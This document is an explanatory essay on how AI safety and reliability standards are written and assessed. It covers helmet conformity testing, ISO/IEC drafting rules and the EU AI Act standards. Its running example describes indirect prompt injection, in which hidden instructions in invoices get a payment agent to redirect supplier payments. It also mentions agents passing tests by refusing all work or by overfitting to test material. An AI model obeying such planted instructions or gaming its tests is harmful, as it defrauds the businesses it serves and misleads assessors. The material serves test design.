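# Technical standards for AI safety and reliability: what makes a standard assessable, and why standards for AI agents are immature

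## What is a technical standard, and who checks that it has been met?

A technical standard is a published document in which a recognised body or consortium sets out requirements, methods or definitions for repeated use. There are standards for screw threads, paper sizes and fire doors, and standards for artificial intelligence (AI) have been appearing since the late 2010s. A requirement is a provision that anyone claiming to conform to the standard must meet without deviation. Much of the rest of a typical standard is explanation and advice, and following the advice is not necessary to conform.

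Safety and reliability are two of the properties that writers of AI standards most want to define precisely. Safety is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm. Reliability is how consistently a system does what it should, under stated conditions, for a stated time or number of uses. A system, such as an AI agent, can easily have one without the other, though people often confuse the two.

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a series of actions using software tools, mostly without a human approving each step. The US standards agency, NIST, describes agents more loosely, as systems that can automate complex tasks on behalf of users. The software around the model, called the scaffold, makes the model an agent by giving it tools, memory, permissions and instructions.

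Suppose a firm buys an AI agent to pay its suppliers' invoices. If the agent gets every amount and due date right over ten thousand invoices, it is very reliable, but if it pays forged invoices as promptly as genuine ones, it is also unsafe. An agent that gives up on a third of the invoices and leaves them for a clerk is unreliable but does little harm. The firm would presumably want some assurance of both reliability and safety before giving an agent access to its bank account. A standard can provide that assurance only if someone can check whether the agent meets it.

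### Standards, laws and other documents

News reports often use "standards" for several other kinds of document with similar purposes, including laws. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024 according to the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, is a law and binds every company within its scope. Standards from the big international bodies are voluntary, but *Conformity assessment* (2025), an ISO/IEC guide for people who draft standards, explains that a regulation or contract can make them compulsory. For example, the agent's supplier can ignore ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its AI, until the firm writes it into the purchase agreement.

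A voluntary framework, such as NIST's 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, is looser still. It is organised advice on how to find, measure and handle AI risks. An organisation can follow the advice well or badly, but there is no agreed point at which the organisation has failed.

A code of practice is more closely tied to the law. The European Commission has endorsed one for general-purpose AI models. Companies choose whether to sign it, and those that do can use it to show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act.

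Communication protocols cause more confusion, because many of them are standards. A protocol fixes the form of the messages that programs exchange. The Model Context Protocol, which the AI company Anthropic released in 2024, gives models a uniform way to call outside tools such as a calendar or a payment system. An agent could follow it exactly and still pay the forged invoice, since conformity shows only that the payment request was well formed. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) reports that NIST put industry-led standards and community-led open protocols under separate headings when it launched a programme on agents in February 2026.

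A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. MMLU, an early and widely used benchmark for language models, has roughly 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. It produces a score, but nobody has set a minimum score that a model should reach before it is put on the market.

### The bodies that write them

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a non-governmental organisation in Geneva that brings together experts from more than 170 countries to write voluntary standards by consensus, according to iTeh Standards' *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42*. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) does the same for electrical and electronic technology. Their joint committee on AI, SC 42, dates from 2017 and has its secretariat at the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), according to ISO.

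The European counterpart is JTC 21, a joint committee of the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC. According to CEN-CENELEC, it adopts international standards where they fit, including some from SC 42, and writes its own where European law or markets need something different. Much of its work is meant to produce harmonised standards for the AI Act. A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission has requested, reviewed and cited in the EU's Official Journal in support of a law. A company that follows one gains a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities presume its product meets the parts of the law that the standard covers.

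NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is a non-regulatory agency in the US Department of Commerce that works on measurement science, guidelines and voluntary standards. Its AI centre began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest name was adopted because the federal government now uses "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts consider this change more aspirational than accurate. Documents from before the change use the older name. The centre helps industry with standards and evaluates AI systems for national-security risks under voluntary agreements with developers, according to NIST's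 *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is an open community of engineers that writes the internet's protocols, including those that carry web pages and encrypt them in transit.

### Four kinds of standard

"It meets the standard" can mean very different things to the firm with the invoices, depending on what kind of standard it is.

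A terminology standard, such as ISO/IEC 22989 for AI, defines terms. It lets a buyer and supplier sign a contract knowing that they mean the same thing by "AI system", but it sets no requirements that an agent could pass or fail.

Management system standards, such as ISO/IEC 42001 and the quality standard ISO 9001, apply to an organisation. A certificate means that an auditor found the supplier has procedures for tasks such as assigning responsibility and reviewing risks, and that it uses them. The firm cannot learn from the certificate how the agent behaves when a forged invoice arrives.

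Standards of this kind still matter in practice. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a technical report on assessing AI, says that under Europe's earlier medical device rules, assessors expected software manufacturers to submit their whole quality system for examination, even where the law offered routes that relied on checking the product. The assessors reasoned that nobody can test software exhaustively, so product checks alone give too little assurance. The current rules no longer make that examination mandatory for software, but according to the report, no software manufacturer is known to have chosen to go without it.

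When most people hear the word "standard", they think of product or performance standards. These set limits on how the product itself must perform, such as how much of a blow a helmet must absorb. A pass means that samples of the product stayed within those limits in the tests, but the product may perform differently in untested conditions.

The fourth kind, the test method standard, describes only how to measure something. An AI example is ISO/IEC TS 4213, which covers measuring the performance of machine-learning classifiers (systems that sort inputs into categories). If two suppliers follow the same method, the firm can compare their figures, but the method does not determine whether the better figure is good enough for the firm's bank account.

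One document can combine several of these. The American rule for bicycle helmets, for example, sets performance limits and specifies how to measure performance and certify the result. It is also written directly into law, so makers must follow it.

### How a bicycle helmet passes

Conformity assessment means showing that something meets specified requirements. CEN's *European Standards and conformity assessment* divides it into selection, determination, review, decision and attestation. Schemes for goods in continuous production usually add surveillance.

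Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), the maker first divides its output into production lots of essentially identical helmets and takes samples from every lot. The standard's own tests need at least eight helmets of each size, according to *Bicycle Helmets Business Guidance* from the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC). For at least four hours before testing, two of the eight stay at room temperature, two at around −15 °C, two at about 50 °C, and two under water. Helmets are used in different kinds of weather, and foam that works at room temperature might not work in the cold.

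Determination is the gathering of evidence, which for helmets mostly means drop tests. The tester straps the helmet to a metal head with an accelerometer inside and drops it onto a steel anvil. The flat anvil represents pavement, and the helmet must strike it at 6.2 metres per second, which takes a fall of about two metres. Testers also use a rounded anvil and one shaped like a kerb. Four helmets take four blows each and another four take one each, for twenty impacts in all. The helmet fails if the accelerometer reads more than 300 g (three hundred times the acceleration of gravity) in any single impact. The regulation requires testers to choose the points of impact that make the test most severe. Other tests cover the rider's side vision, the stretch of the straps and whether the helmet rolls off the head.

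Staff must also check the instruments at the start and end of each test day by dropping an aluminium ball onto a rubber-like pad. After three warm-up drops, the next three readings must all be between 380 and 425 g and within 20 g of one another. Readings outside these limits indicate a problem with the equipment, so the laboratory can't use it to judge helmets.

Next, someone reviews whether the evidence is sound and sufficient, and decides whether the helmets meet the standard. If a sample fails, the maker cannot certify any helmet in that lot until it has done enough to make it reasonably likely that no noncompliant helmets remain. If the samples pass, the maker attests to compliance on a durable label inside each helmet, which also identifies the maker and the lot. The helmet must also carry a warning that no helmet can protect against every impact, a limit that passing a performance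 standard does not remove.

The last stage is surveillance. A change of parts, supplier or production method that could affect compliance starts a new lot, which needs new tests. The maker must keep its records for at least three years and be able to produce them within 48 hours. CPSC also runs its own tests, and selling a helmet that fails the standard is an offence even if the maker certified it properly.

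### Who does the checking, and who checks them

The maker can do all of this itself. This is first-party assessment, in which whoever provides the thing also assesses it. In second-party assessment, the assessor has an interest in using it, as when a company audits its suppliers. In third-party assessment, the assessor is independent of the provider and has no interest in the product as a user. ISO does not certify anyone itself, and it reserves the word "certification" for third-party assessment, but American law calls the helmet maker's own label a certificate.

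In the United States, adult and children's bicycle helmets must meet the same 300 g limit, but the rules on who tests them differ. The maker of an adult helmet may run its own testing programme or hire an independent laboratory. Children's helmets, which the Bicycle Helmet Safety Institute's *CPSIA testing requirements for bicycle helmets* interprets as those for riders up to age 12, must go to an outside laboratory that CPSC has accepted. According to CPSC's *Third Party Testing Guidance*, there are more than 600 such laboratories.

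Testing laboratories can be independent of manufacturers to different degrees. CPSC counts a laboratory as third-party if the manufacturer does not own, manage or control it, but it can also accept a manufacturer's own laboratory that is "firewalled". Such a laboratory has to show that the parent company cannot influence its results, and that staff can report any attempt to the regulator in confidence. This seems sensible where manufacturers own the best equipment, but it depends on the regulator being able to tell whether the firewall works.

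Accreditation gives people a reason to trust the laboratory. It is a formal finding by an authoritative body that an assessor is competent, impartial and consistent in particular tasks. Testing laboratories must meet ISO/IEC 17025, which covers both technical skill and freedom from commercial pressure, and accreditation bodies must meet ISO/IEC 17011. Since 1 January 2026 a single organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation (2026), has overseen this system worldwide, replacing two earlier ones. The CEN-CENELEC report on AI divides the system into five levels, with the product or organisation under assessment at level 5 and the accreditation bodies at level 1. No level sits above the accreditation bodies, so the system ultimately relies on them to assess one another by peer evaluation.

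The practical benefit is that a test result from one country can be accepted in another. ILAC, one of the two earlier organisations, quotes a manager at the US Consumer Product Safety Commission who mentions bike helmets from Taiwan and Italy and says that testing by an accredited laboratory gives the agency more confidence in them.

However, a laboratory is accredited only for specific tests, and CPSC warns manufacturers that one product may need several laboratories because none of them covers every rule. To be accredited for testing agents that pay invoices, a laboratory would first have to show the accreditor a written method for testing them.

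## What makes a requirement assessable?

A laboratory has to know what invoice agents must achieve before it can write a method for testing them. Suppose the firm writes into its purchase agreement that the agent "shall be adequately robust to malicious instructions in documents it reads". Security researchers call attacks that use such instructions indirect prompt injection. For example, a fraudster can hide text in an invoice telling the agent to change a supplier's bank details, and an agent that follows the hidden text will send that supplier's future payments to the fraudster.

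A requirement is assessable when competent assessors, given the same system and evidence, can decide whether the system meets it and reach the same answer. A requirement that an agent be "adequately robust" is not assessable, because two competent testers could examine the same agent for a month and disagree without either making a mistake.

### The rules for writing requirements

Part 2 of the ISO/IEC Directives, the manual for drafting international standards, prohibits sentences like the one in the purchase agreement. It defines a requirement as consisting of "objectively verifiable criteria", and writers may include only requirements that someone can verify. They may not use phrases such as "sufficiently strong" or "of adequate strength", because these are subjective. "Adequately robust" is subjective in the same way. The Japanese standards bodies still cite the ninth edition of Part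 2, from 2021 (JISC/JSA, 2026), and its wording on this point is the same as in the eighth.

In these documents, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" marks a recommendation. The firm's sentence uses "shall" but contains nothing an assessor can verify. A standard must also make sense to qualified people who took no part in writing it. The committee members may all know what they meant by "robust", but a tester in another country has to work it out from the text alone.

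One rule bars standards writers from specifying a product's stability, reliability or lifetime unless they know of a test method that can verify the claim in a reasonably short time. A manufacturer's guarantee does not substitute for such a test, because it is a commercial promise, not a technical property of the product.

Hardware engineers often deal with the time problem by speeding up wear. IEC's *Methods for product accelerated testing* (2023) gives guidance on finding design weaknesses and measuring reliability in less time. Running a component hot for a few weeks can simulate years of ordinary use, if engineers know how heat affects it. Software does not wear out in this way, and a tester can run many copies of an agent at once, so testing it on ten thousand invoices might take an afternoon. But the tester cannot include frauds that no one has devised yet. A requirement that the agent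 resist all attacks for five years would therefore break the rule, while a requirement that it resist a described set of attacks could satisfy it.

### Four wooden legs

A requirement can be easy to verify and still be a poor one. The ISO/IEC Directives give the example "The table shall have four wooden legs". Anyone can check this by looking, but it excludes a good steel table and allows a wooden one that wobbles. The alternative is to require the table to pass certain tests of stability and strength, and let the maker decide how to build it. ISO/IEC calls this the performance principle and tells writers to follow it whenever possible, because it leaves the most room for technical development.

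For the invoice agent, a requirement like "four wooden legs" might be "the agent shall have a filter that scans documents for hidden instructions". An assessor could confirm in minutes that the filter exists, though it might catch almost nothing. A supplier would fail if it had solved the problem differently, perhaps by giving the agent no power to change bank details.

The Directives state that testing against performance requirements can become complicated, expensive and slow. They also warn writers not to leave out an important feature by accident. Such an omission seems to me the more serious risk for AI.

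Copying a proven design keeps all its strengths, including those nobody thought to write down, but a maker who has to pass a list of tests only has to give the buyer what the tests cover.

When standards writers cannot work out what performance to require, they may specify a particular material or product, as long as they also allow anything that proves equally suitable. In some fields they may also set requirements for the manufacturing process. The Directives cite pressure vessels as a product for which even inspection of the process can be necessary. Europe's medical device assessors reasoned similarly when they examined software makers' quality systems.

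### Keeping the requirement apart from the checking

ISO/IEC 17007 is the guide for people whose standards someone will later have to check. Its second edition, which ISO/IEC published in February 2026, has five principles. The one with the most practical consequences is the separation of three types of provision:

- requirements for the object of assessment, which is whatever the requirements apply to
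- methods for a single checking activity, such as a test
- rules and methodology for the assessment as a whole, such as who carries it out and what certificate follows.

ISO/IEC explained in a draft it circulated in 2024 why requirements should be kept separate from assessment methodology. Suppliers must meet the requirements and assessors must follow the methodology, so a contract can point each party to its own document. Users also want different amounts of checking. If a standard for invoice agents required certification by an outside body, a small firm that only wanted the supplier's own declaration might not use it. Test methods can go in a separate section of the requirements document if assessors need them to get consistent results. Choices about who tests, where to pick the samples, what mark to issue and what surveillance to carry out belong elsewhere.

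Bicycle helmets show the benefit. The American regulator can change the rules on who may test them without touching the 300 g limit.

Under the principle of neutrality, writers should word a requirement so that the supplier, the buyer and an independent body could each demonstrate that the object meets it. "The agent shall satisfy the certification body" fails because only the certification body can apply it.

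Another principle is that assessment should follow the functions from selection to surveillance, as it did for the helmets. The 2024 draft distinguishes a statement that the samples met the requirements from a statement of conformity, which also means that the whole demonstration was suitable and adequate. A laboratory might truthfully report that an agent passed every test, and a reviewer might still refuse to attest to conformity because all the test invoices were in English and half the firm's suppliers write in Polish.

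ISO/IEC 17007 also directs writers to existing international documents on good practice, such as those for laboratories and accreditation bodies, so that writers do not invent new rules for each scheme.

The remaining principle is comparability. In the 2009 edition, ISO/IEC asked for requirements clear and detailed enough to make assessment results comparable and reproducible. Readers of those results should be able to compare how different makers' products meet the standard, and to compare the verdicts of different assessors. Without comparable results, a supplier can shop around for a lenient laboratory, and a regulator has little reason to accept a test result from abroad.

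Measurement scientists distinguish repeatability from reproducibility. Repeatability is how closely results agree when the same laboratory repeats a test under the same conditions. Reproducibility is how closely they agree when different laboratories run the test with their own staff and equipment. The daily instrument check for helmets partly covers both. Readings close to one another are a sign of repeatability, and using the same permitted range for every laboratory keeps readings roughly similar across laboratories.

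AI agents make repeatability and reproducibility harder to achieve. Many models generate text partly at random, so the same hidden instruction may fool an agent in one run but not the next. A repeatable test therefore has to give a consistent rate over many runs. Reproducibility also depends on definitions. If one laboratory counts every payment the agent starts to prepare and another counts only completed transfers, they can get very different rates from identical logs.

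### A checklist of six elements

The standards system's own documents together set out what an assessable requirement needs, though neither the Directives nor ISO/IEC 17007 lists it all in one place. The 2009 edition of ISO/IEC 17007 calls for standards to state outcomes, with limiting values and tolerances where relevant, and the methods for determining them. These give a property, a threshold and a test method. The standard's scope has to identify the object being assessed. Laboratories need a decision rule to turn an uncertain measurement into a pass or a fail, and surveillance exists because a result may not remain valid.

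| Element | In the bicycle helmet rule | What can go wrong for the agent without it |
|---|---|---|
| Object | A production lot of essentially identical helmets | The supplier tests one version and sells another with wider permissions |
| Property | Peak acceleration of the metal head | One tester looks for misdirected payments and another for leaked data |
| Test method | Drops onto three shapes of anvil, after heat, cold or soaking | Laboratories use easier or harder attacks and get different rates |
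| Threshold | 300 g | Everyone agrees that the agent obeys 3% of hidden instructions, but nobody knows whether that is a pass |
| Decision rule | Any single reading above the limit is a failure | An agent close to the threshold passes with one assessor and fails with another |
| Validity over time | A change that could affect compliance starts a new lot | The supplier replaces the model in March and keeps using January's certificate |

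The decision rule is the easiest element to overlook. Helmet testers compare each reading directly with the 300 g limit, without allowing for measurement error, although two laboratories at opposite ends of the permitted calibration range could differ by more than 10% on similar impacts. A helmet that reads 295 g in one laboratory might fail in the other, so a prudent manufacturer aims well below the limit. Standards writers could instead build a margin for error into the rule. European Accreditation says that even ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing laboratories, introduces pass-or-fail statements only "weakly".

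A standard, like the product it covers, has to remain valid over time. According to JISC/JSA, a committee must receive a recommendation to confirm, revise, amend or withdraw a standard before its stability date. The review behind that recommendation should consider whether the standard has become outdated. References to other documents can also affect whether a requirement stays current. If the agent's requirement refers to an outside list of known attacks without giving a date, the latest version applies by convention, so the requirement becomes harder to meet whenever someone adds to the list. If the reference is dated, the requirement stays the same even when fraudsters adopt new attacks.

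### Rewriting the firm's requirement

The checklist can turn "adequately robust" into something a laboratory could test. The numbers that follow are only illustrations.

The firm defines the object of assessment as the exact version of the model, together with its standing instructions, tools and permissions, which include reading email attachments and scheduling payments of up to €10,000. Naming only "the agent" would not be enough, because the same model may be harmless with one set of tools and dangerous with another.

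The firm chooses the attack success rate as the property to measure, which is the share of test documents after which the agent attempts an action specified in the hidden text but not in the firm's instructions. An attempt counts even if the bank blocks the payment, because the requirement applies to the agent, not the bank.

The test method takes the most text to specify. The tester draws 2,000 invoices at random from a large pool, each with one hidden instruction. A written procedure fixes the mix of attacks in the pool, including white text on a white background, false messages from the finance director and instructions split across two pages. A fresh copy of the agent handles each invoice, using a dummy payment system, and a program checks its actions against a list of forbidden actions for that invoice.

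The threshold is 1%. An agent that refused to process anything would meet it, so the firm also requires the agent to correctly handle at least 95% of ordinary invoices.

Twenty successful attacks in 2,000 would be exactly 1%, but an agent somewhat worse than that could get the same result by luck. The firm therefore allows at most 12, so an agent with a true rate of 1% or more has less than a 5% chance of passing. The drawback is that an agent with a true rate of 0.5% would fail about one time in five. For ordinary invoices, where a mistake only takes up a clerk's time, the firm uses the measured rate without allowing for luck.

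The finished requirement might read:

> In the configuration listed in Annex A, the agent shall have an attack success rate below 1% and shall correctly process at least 95% of ordinary invoices. The agent passes if, under the test method in Annex B, it attempts to carry out the hidden instruction in no more than 12 of 2,000 documents and correctly processes at least 950 of 1,000 ordinary invoices.

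Any change to the configuration creates a new object, which needs its own test. The firm also wants a retest every six months with new attacks, but under the separation principle, that requirement and the choice of laboratory belong in a different document.

Two laboratories could now test the agent and expect to agree in most cases. But the new wording covers much less than the old. It deals only with invoices, although the agent may also read emails, web pages and its own stored notes. It counts a misdirected payment of €5 the same as one of €10,000. The pool contains only the kinds of attack that its creators thought of.

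The rate also applies to each document, and a fraudster can keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, someone who sends 100 invoices has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and a fraudster who learns from each failure may do better. "Adequately robust" arguably covered all of this, but the firm could not use it to show that the supplier had fallen short.

### The Paris Call

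Political declarations often use wording that a standards committee would have to reject. On 9 November 2026, nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call on the safety of frontier models (the most advanced AI models). Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) records that developers committed to support evaluation by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The same sentence adds that this support should be "as appropriate" and consistent with existing practices.

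If a signatory released a model without any outside evaluation and explained that it did not consider one appropriate, nobody could show from the text that the company had broken its promise. The text does not define which models count as frontier models, or specify what evaluators should measure or what result would be a cause for concern. The commitment to have mechanisms for shutting models down is more concrete, since an inspector could ask to see one, but it has no time limit or test.

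*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French group CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks enforcement power. Penalties alone would not make it enforceable, because a regulator would still have to show that a company had failed to do what was "appropriate".

The Paris Call's loose wording probably helped it get eighteen signatures, so it would be unfair to judge it as a failed standard. The signatories also promised to support common technical standards and to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standardised format. The elements missing from the Call would have to go in those standards.

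### When the test misses the point

Critics of precise requirements argue that what is easy to verify may not be what matters. The helmet test measures how sharply the head slows down in a straight line. Cyclists often hit the road at an angle, which also twists the head, and twisting can injure the brain. The 300 g limit does not cover this twisting. A test is valid to the extent that it measures what people care about, and laboratories can agree on the results of a test that isn't valid.

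A fixed test also gives suppliers a reason to optimise for it. In 2015, US regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise the official emissions test and run their full pollution controls only during it. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. An AI supplier could get a similar result without meaning to cheat. An agent trained repeatedly on published test invoices may learn the habits of the people who wrote them and still be easy for a real fraudster to fool.

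These are good reasons to interpret a pass cautiously, but weaker reasons to go back to requiring that a system be "adequately robust". A tester would still have to choose the attacks and the pass mark, and the buyer would not know what the tester had chosen.

One reply is to require evidence that a test is valid before relying on it. The invoice standard's writers could compare agents' test results with the number of frauds they later fall for, and revise the test if the two are unrelated. This works best when failures are common and firms report them. Rare and serious harms may produce too few cases to learn from for years, and a firm that has paid a fraudster may prefer not to disclose it.

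Another is to hide the test material and replace it regularly. Helmet makers know the anvils and the limit, but the tester must choose the most severe points of impact, so strengthening a few familiar spots is not enough. But secrecy conflicts with the advice in the first edition of ISO/IEC 17007 that any interested party should be able to carry out the testing. A reasonable compromise is to publish the procedure for producing test invoices and keep the invoices secret. Even then, a supplier that fails will find the verdict hard to challenge, and this year's 0.6% may not be comparable with last year's if the new attacks are harder. Testers can reuse some old invoices to compare the two years, but those are the most likely to have leaked.

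Standards writers can also use several measures at once, as the firm did when it added ordinary invoices to stop an agent from passing by refusing all work. The firm could also measure the money lost per successful attack, or how often human experts succeed when given a week to break the agent. Each added measure makes it harder for an unsafe agent to pass, but it also makes testing more expensive and a sound agent more likely to fail by chance. Averaging the results would make such chance failures less likely, but it would also let a good score on routine work hide a bad one on fraud.

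## What do today's AI standards ask for, and what does passing them prove?

The firm could write a requirement with all six elements because it knew exactly what its agent was for. General AI standards have to fit everything from chatbots to software that reads X-rays, and none of the main ones sets a minimum level of safety or reliability for AI systems.

SC 42, the international AI standards committee, had published 44 standards by July 2026 and was working on another 48, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from the Luxembourg government. Most of these standards let an assessor check how an organisation runs its AI work, or how someone took a measurement. But the provider, the organisation that develops the system and puts it on the market, usually decides whether the result is good enough.

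### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, requires an organisation to adopt a policy on AI, assign responsibilities, assess the risks of its AI systems and their effects on people, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An annex lists 38 controls on matters such as data, documentation and suppliers. The organisation decides which of these it needs and records its reasons for leaving out the rest.

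A certification auditor interviews staff, reads a sample of records and checks that people follow the procedures, but does not have to run the AI system.

Suppose two suppliers of invoice agents apply for ISO/IEC 42001 certification. The lax supplier's policy is to release an agent if it obeys fewer than 5% of hidden instructions. Its latest agent obeyed 4%, and the responsible manager signed the release. The strict supplier's limit is 0.5%, but it released an agent that obeyed 0.8% because nobody read the test report. An auditor would probably record a nonconformity at the strict supplier and none at the lax one, although the strict supplier's agent obeys only a fifth as many hidden instructions. The auditor could question whether the lax supplier's risk assessment justifies the 5% limit, but ISO/IEC 42001 contains no figure to compare it with.

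Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026) say in *EN 18286*, a webinar for the certification company BSI, that a 42001 certificate covers the organisation and its AI management system. BSI sells these certificates, so it has no obvious reason to understate what they prove. It also sells separate tests of AI models for fairness and robustness, which it presents as a complement to certification.

A 42001 certificate therefore shows that auditors found a working management system at the time of the audit, within the scope printed on the certificate. The certificate includes no finding about how any product behaves. The firm can still take it as a sign that the supplier has test results, a named person responsible for them and a procedure for dealing with failures, and can ask to see all three. The firm should also read the scope, since the certificate might cover a different department from the one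 that built the agent.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, applies to the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifying management systems, by adding AI-specific rules, including what auditors must know. Better-prepared auditors should make certificates from different bodies easier to compare, but ISO/IEC 42006 does not give auditors a test to run on the product.

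### Measuring without a pass mark

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework sorts its advice under four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and does not lead to a certificate. Under "measure", for example, an organisation should regularly evaluate its system for safety and show that the remaining risk is within its risk tolerance. NIST does not prescribe that tolerance, so two companies could follow the framework equally well and accept very different risks of their AI systems paying a forged invoice.

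The measurement standards deal more directly with the product. ISO/IEC TS 4213 covers classifiers, such as one that an invoice agent might use to separate genuine invoices from forged ones. If 1% of invoices are forged, a classifier that labels every invoice genuine is right 99% of the time but catches no fraud. The specification therefore covers several measures, including recall, the share of forged invoices that the classifier catches, and precision, the share of its fraud alarms that are correct. It sets no minimum for either. SC 42 is preparing a successor that also covers systems that predict quantities, group similar items or make recommendations.

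The ISO/IEC 24029 series is about the robustness of neural networks, the kind of model behind most current AI. One part covers formal methods, which use mathematical proof instead of trials. An assessor might prove that changing each pixel's brightness by up to 2% cannot alter how a network reads a digit on a scanned invoice. The proof would cover every image within that range, including those no tester would think of, but someone still has to decide whether 2% is enough. Proofs also take a lot of computation for large networks, and it is hard to state mathematically what should stay the same when a fraudster adds a misleading sentence to an invoice.

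The ISO/IEC 42119 series, which adapts established software-testing standards to AI, was still under development in July 2026. It could help laboratories plan and report tests consistently. Because it covers testing in general, it is unlikely to set pass levels, which depend on what a system is for.

Documents like these are useful to anyone who already knows what score they require. The firm could cite ISO/IEC TS 4213 in its contract as the method for measuring recall and set the minimum itself.

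### Europe's request for standards

The European Union has made the largest attempt to turn AI law into requirements that someone can check. The AI Act places its most detailed duties on high-risk systems, which could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. These include systems used in hiring and law enforcement, and safety components of some regulated products. The Act does not list paying invoices as a high-risk use, but a system the firm bought to rank job applicants would normally be high-risk.

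In May 2023 the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas. In June 2025 it replaced that request with M/613 to match the final text of the Act. The new request, *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), calls for "objectively verifiable criteria", the same phrase as in the ISO/IEC Directives, though only "where applicable". Each standard must also have an annex that shows which of its clauses support which parts of the Act, and which relevant parts it does not cover.

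The request is less clear about what kind of requirements the standards should contain. Its preamble describes harmonised standards as performance-based, but its annex calls for specifications based on technology, process or methodology. The committee was therefore free to write requirements about how providers work without setting performance thresholds for their systems.

CEN and CENELEC missed the original deadline of April 2025 and then a new one of 31 August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). The second deadline was unrealistic because the Commission set it only ten weeks ahead. The Joint Research Centre had already reported in *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (2024) that committees were struggling to agree on which new documents to write and what each should cover.

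In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up the most delayed drafts. If national members approve one of these drafts at the enquiry stage, it can skip the formal vote that normally follows. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this an exceptional and temporary measure. When a draft skips the vote, comments from the enquiry are not addressed until the next version, so a standard could be published with faults that its reviewers had already pointed out.

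The EU also postponed the duties themselves. Most duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved that date to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by certain other EU safety laws. The regulation cites the late standards as one reason, along with delays in setting up national authorities and conformity assessment arrangements.

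If a type of system was lawfully on the market before the relevant date, providers can keep selling it without meeting the new duties as long as its design does not change significantly. That exemption could last for years for a helmet, but AI providers update their products so often that many may lose it quickly, depending on which changes authorities count as significant.

EN 18286:2026, on quality management, is the first harmonised standard under the Act. CEN-CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after the Commission cited it in the Official Journal, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The other requested standards were still in development in late October, so CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) overstates the effect when it says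 "This standard changes everything". The table matches the ten areas of the request with the main documents on Luxembourg's list.

| Area in the request | Article of the Act | Main document |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | 17 | EN 18286:2026 (cited) |
| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228 (draft) |
| Data quality and governance | 10 | prEN 18284 (draft) |
| Logging | 12 | prEN 18229-1 (draft) |
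| Transparency | 13 | prEN 18229-2 (draft) |
| Human oversight | 14 | prEN 18229-3 (draft) |
| Accuracy | 15 | prEN 18281, for computer vision only (draft) |
| Robustness | 15 | No separate title on the list |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | prEN 18282 (draft) |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | prEN 18285 (draft) |

The documents on accuracy and robustness are the hardest to trace. Slides from the BSI webinar held the same month list prEN 18229-2 as a draft on accuracy and robustness, but Luxembourg's list uses that number for transparency.

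As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for the separate duties that apply to general-purpose AI models, the large models on which most agents run. It points providers to its code of practice, which gives no presumption of conformity.

### Who chooses the number in Article 15?

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". An assessor of a system that ranks job applicants would need to know what level of accuracy is appropriate.

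The Act's preamble, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 74*, ties the required level to the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. The request to CEN and CENELEC defines the state of the art as what people in the field accept as good practice, which need not be the latest research. Neither document gives a figure. Article 15 also directs the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, which would help providers measure accuracy but would not set the level they need.

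The European Commission's *Article 9*, on risk management, comes closer. Providers must test high-risk systems against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose, so they can't run the test first and then pick a threshold that their system meets. But Article 9 doesn't specify the thresholds either.

The request lets providers choose their own accuracy metrics and levels. Standards must require them to "select, declare, and reliably measure" both. The Joint Research Centre had expected a similar approach, because it doubted that standards could prescribe thresholds for every high-risk system. It wanted standards to set out how a provider should choose and what evidence would show that the choice was appropriate.

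Suppose the provider finds that its system agrees with experienced recruiters about 85% of the time. It sets 80% as its threshold, tests the system, and declares the measured level in the instructions for use, as Article 15 requires. An assessor could check that the provider set the threshold before the test, measured agreement properly and reported it honestly. The assessor could also ask whether agreement with recruiters is the right measure, since recruiters may be biased, and why the provider thought 80% was enough, but there is no agreed figure to compare it with.

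In this case the provider does the assessment. The European Commission's *Article 43* prescribes internal control for most of the uses the Act lists, including hiring. Under Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider verifies its own quality management system and examines its own technical documentation. These uses don't need a third-party assessment, although one of BSI's slides incorrectly states that every provider of a high-risk system will need one.

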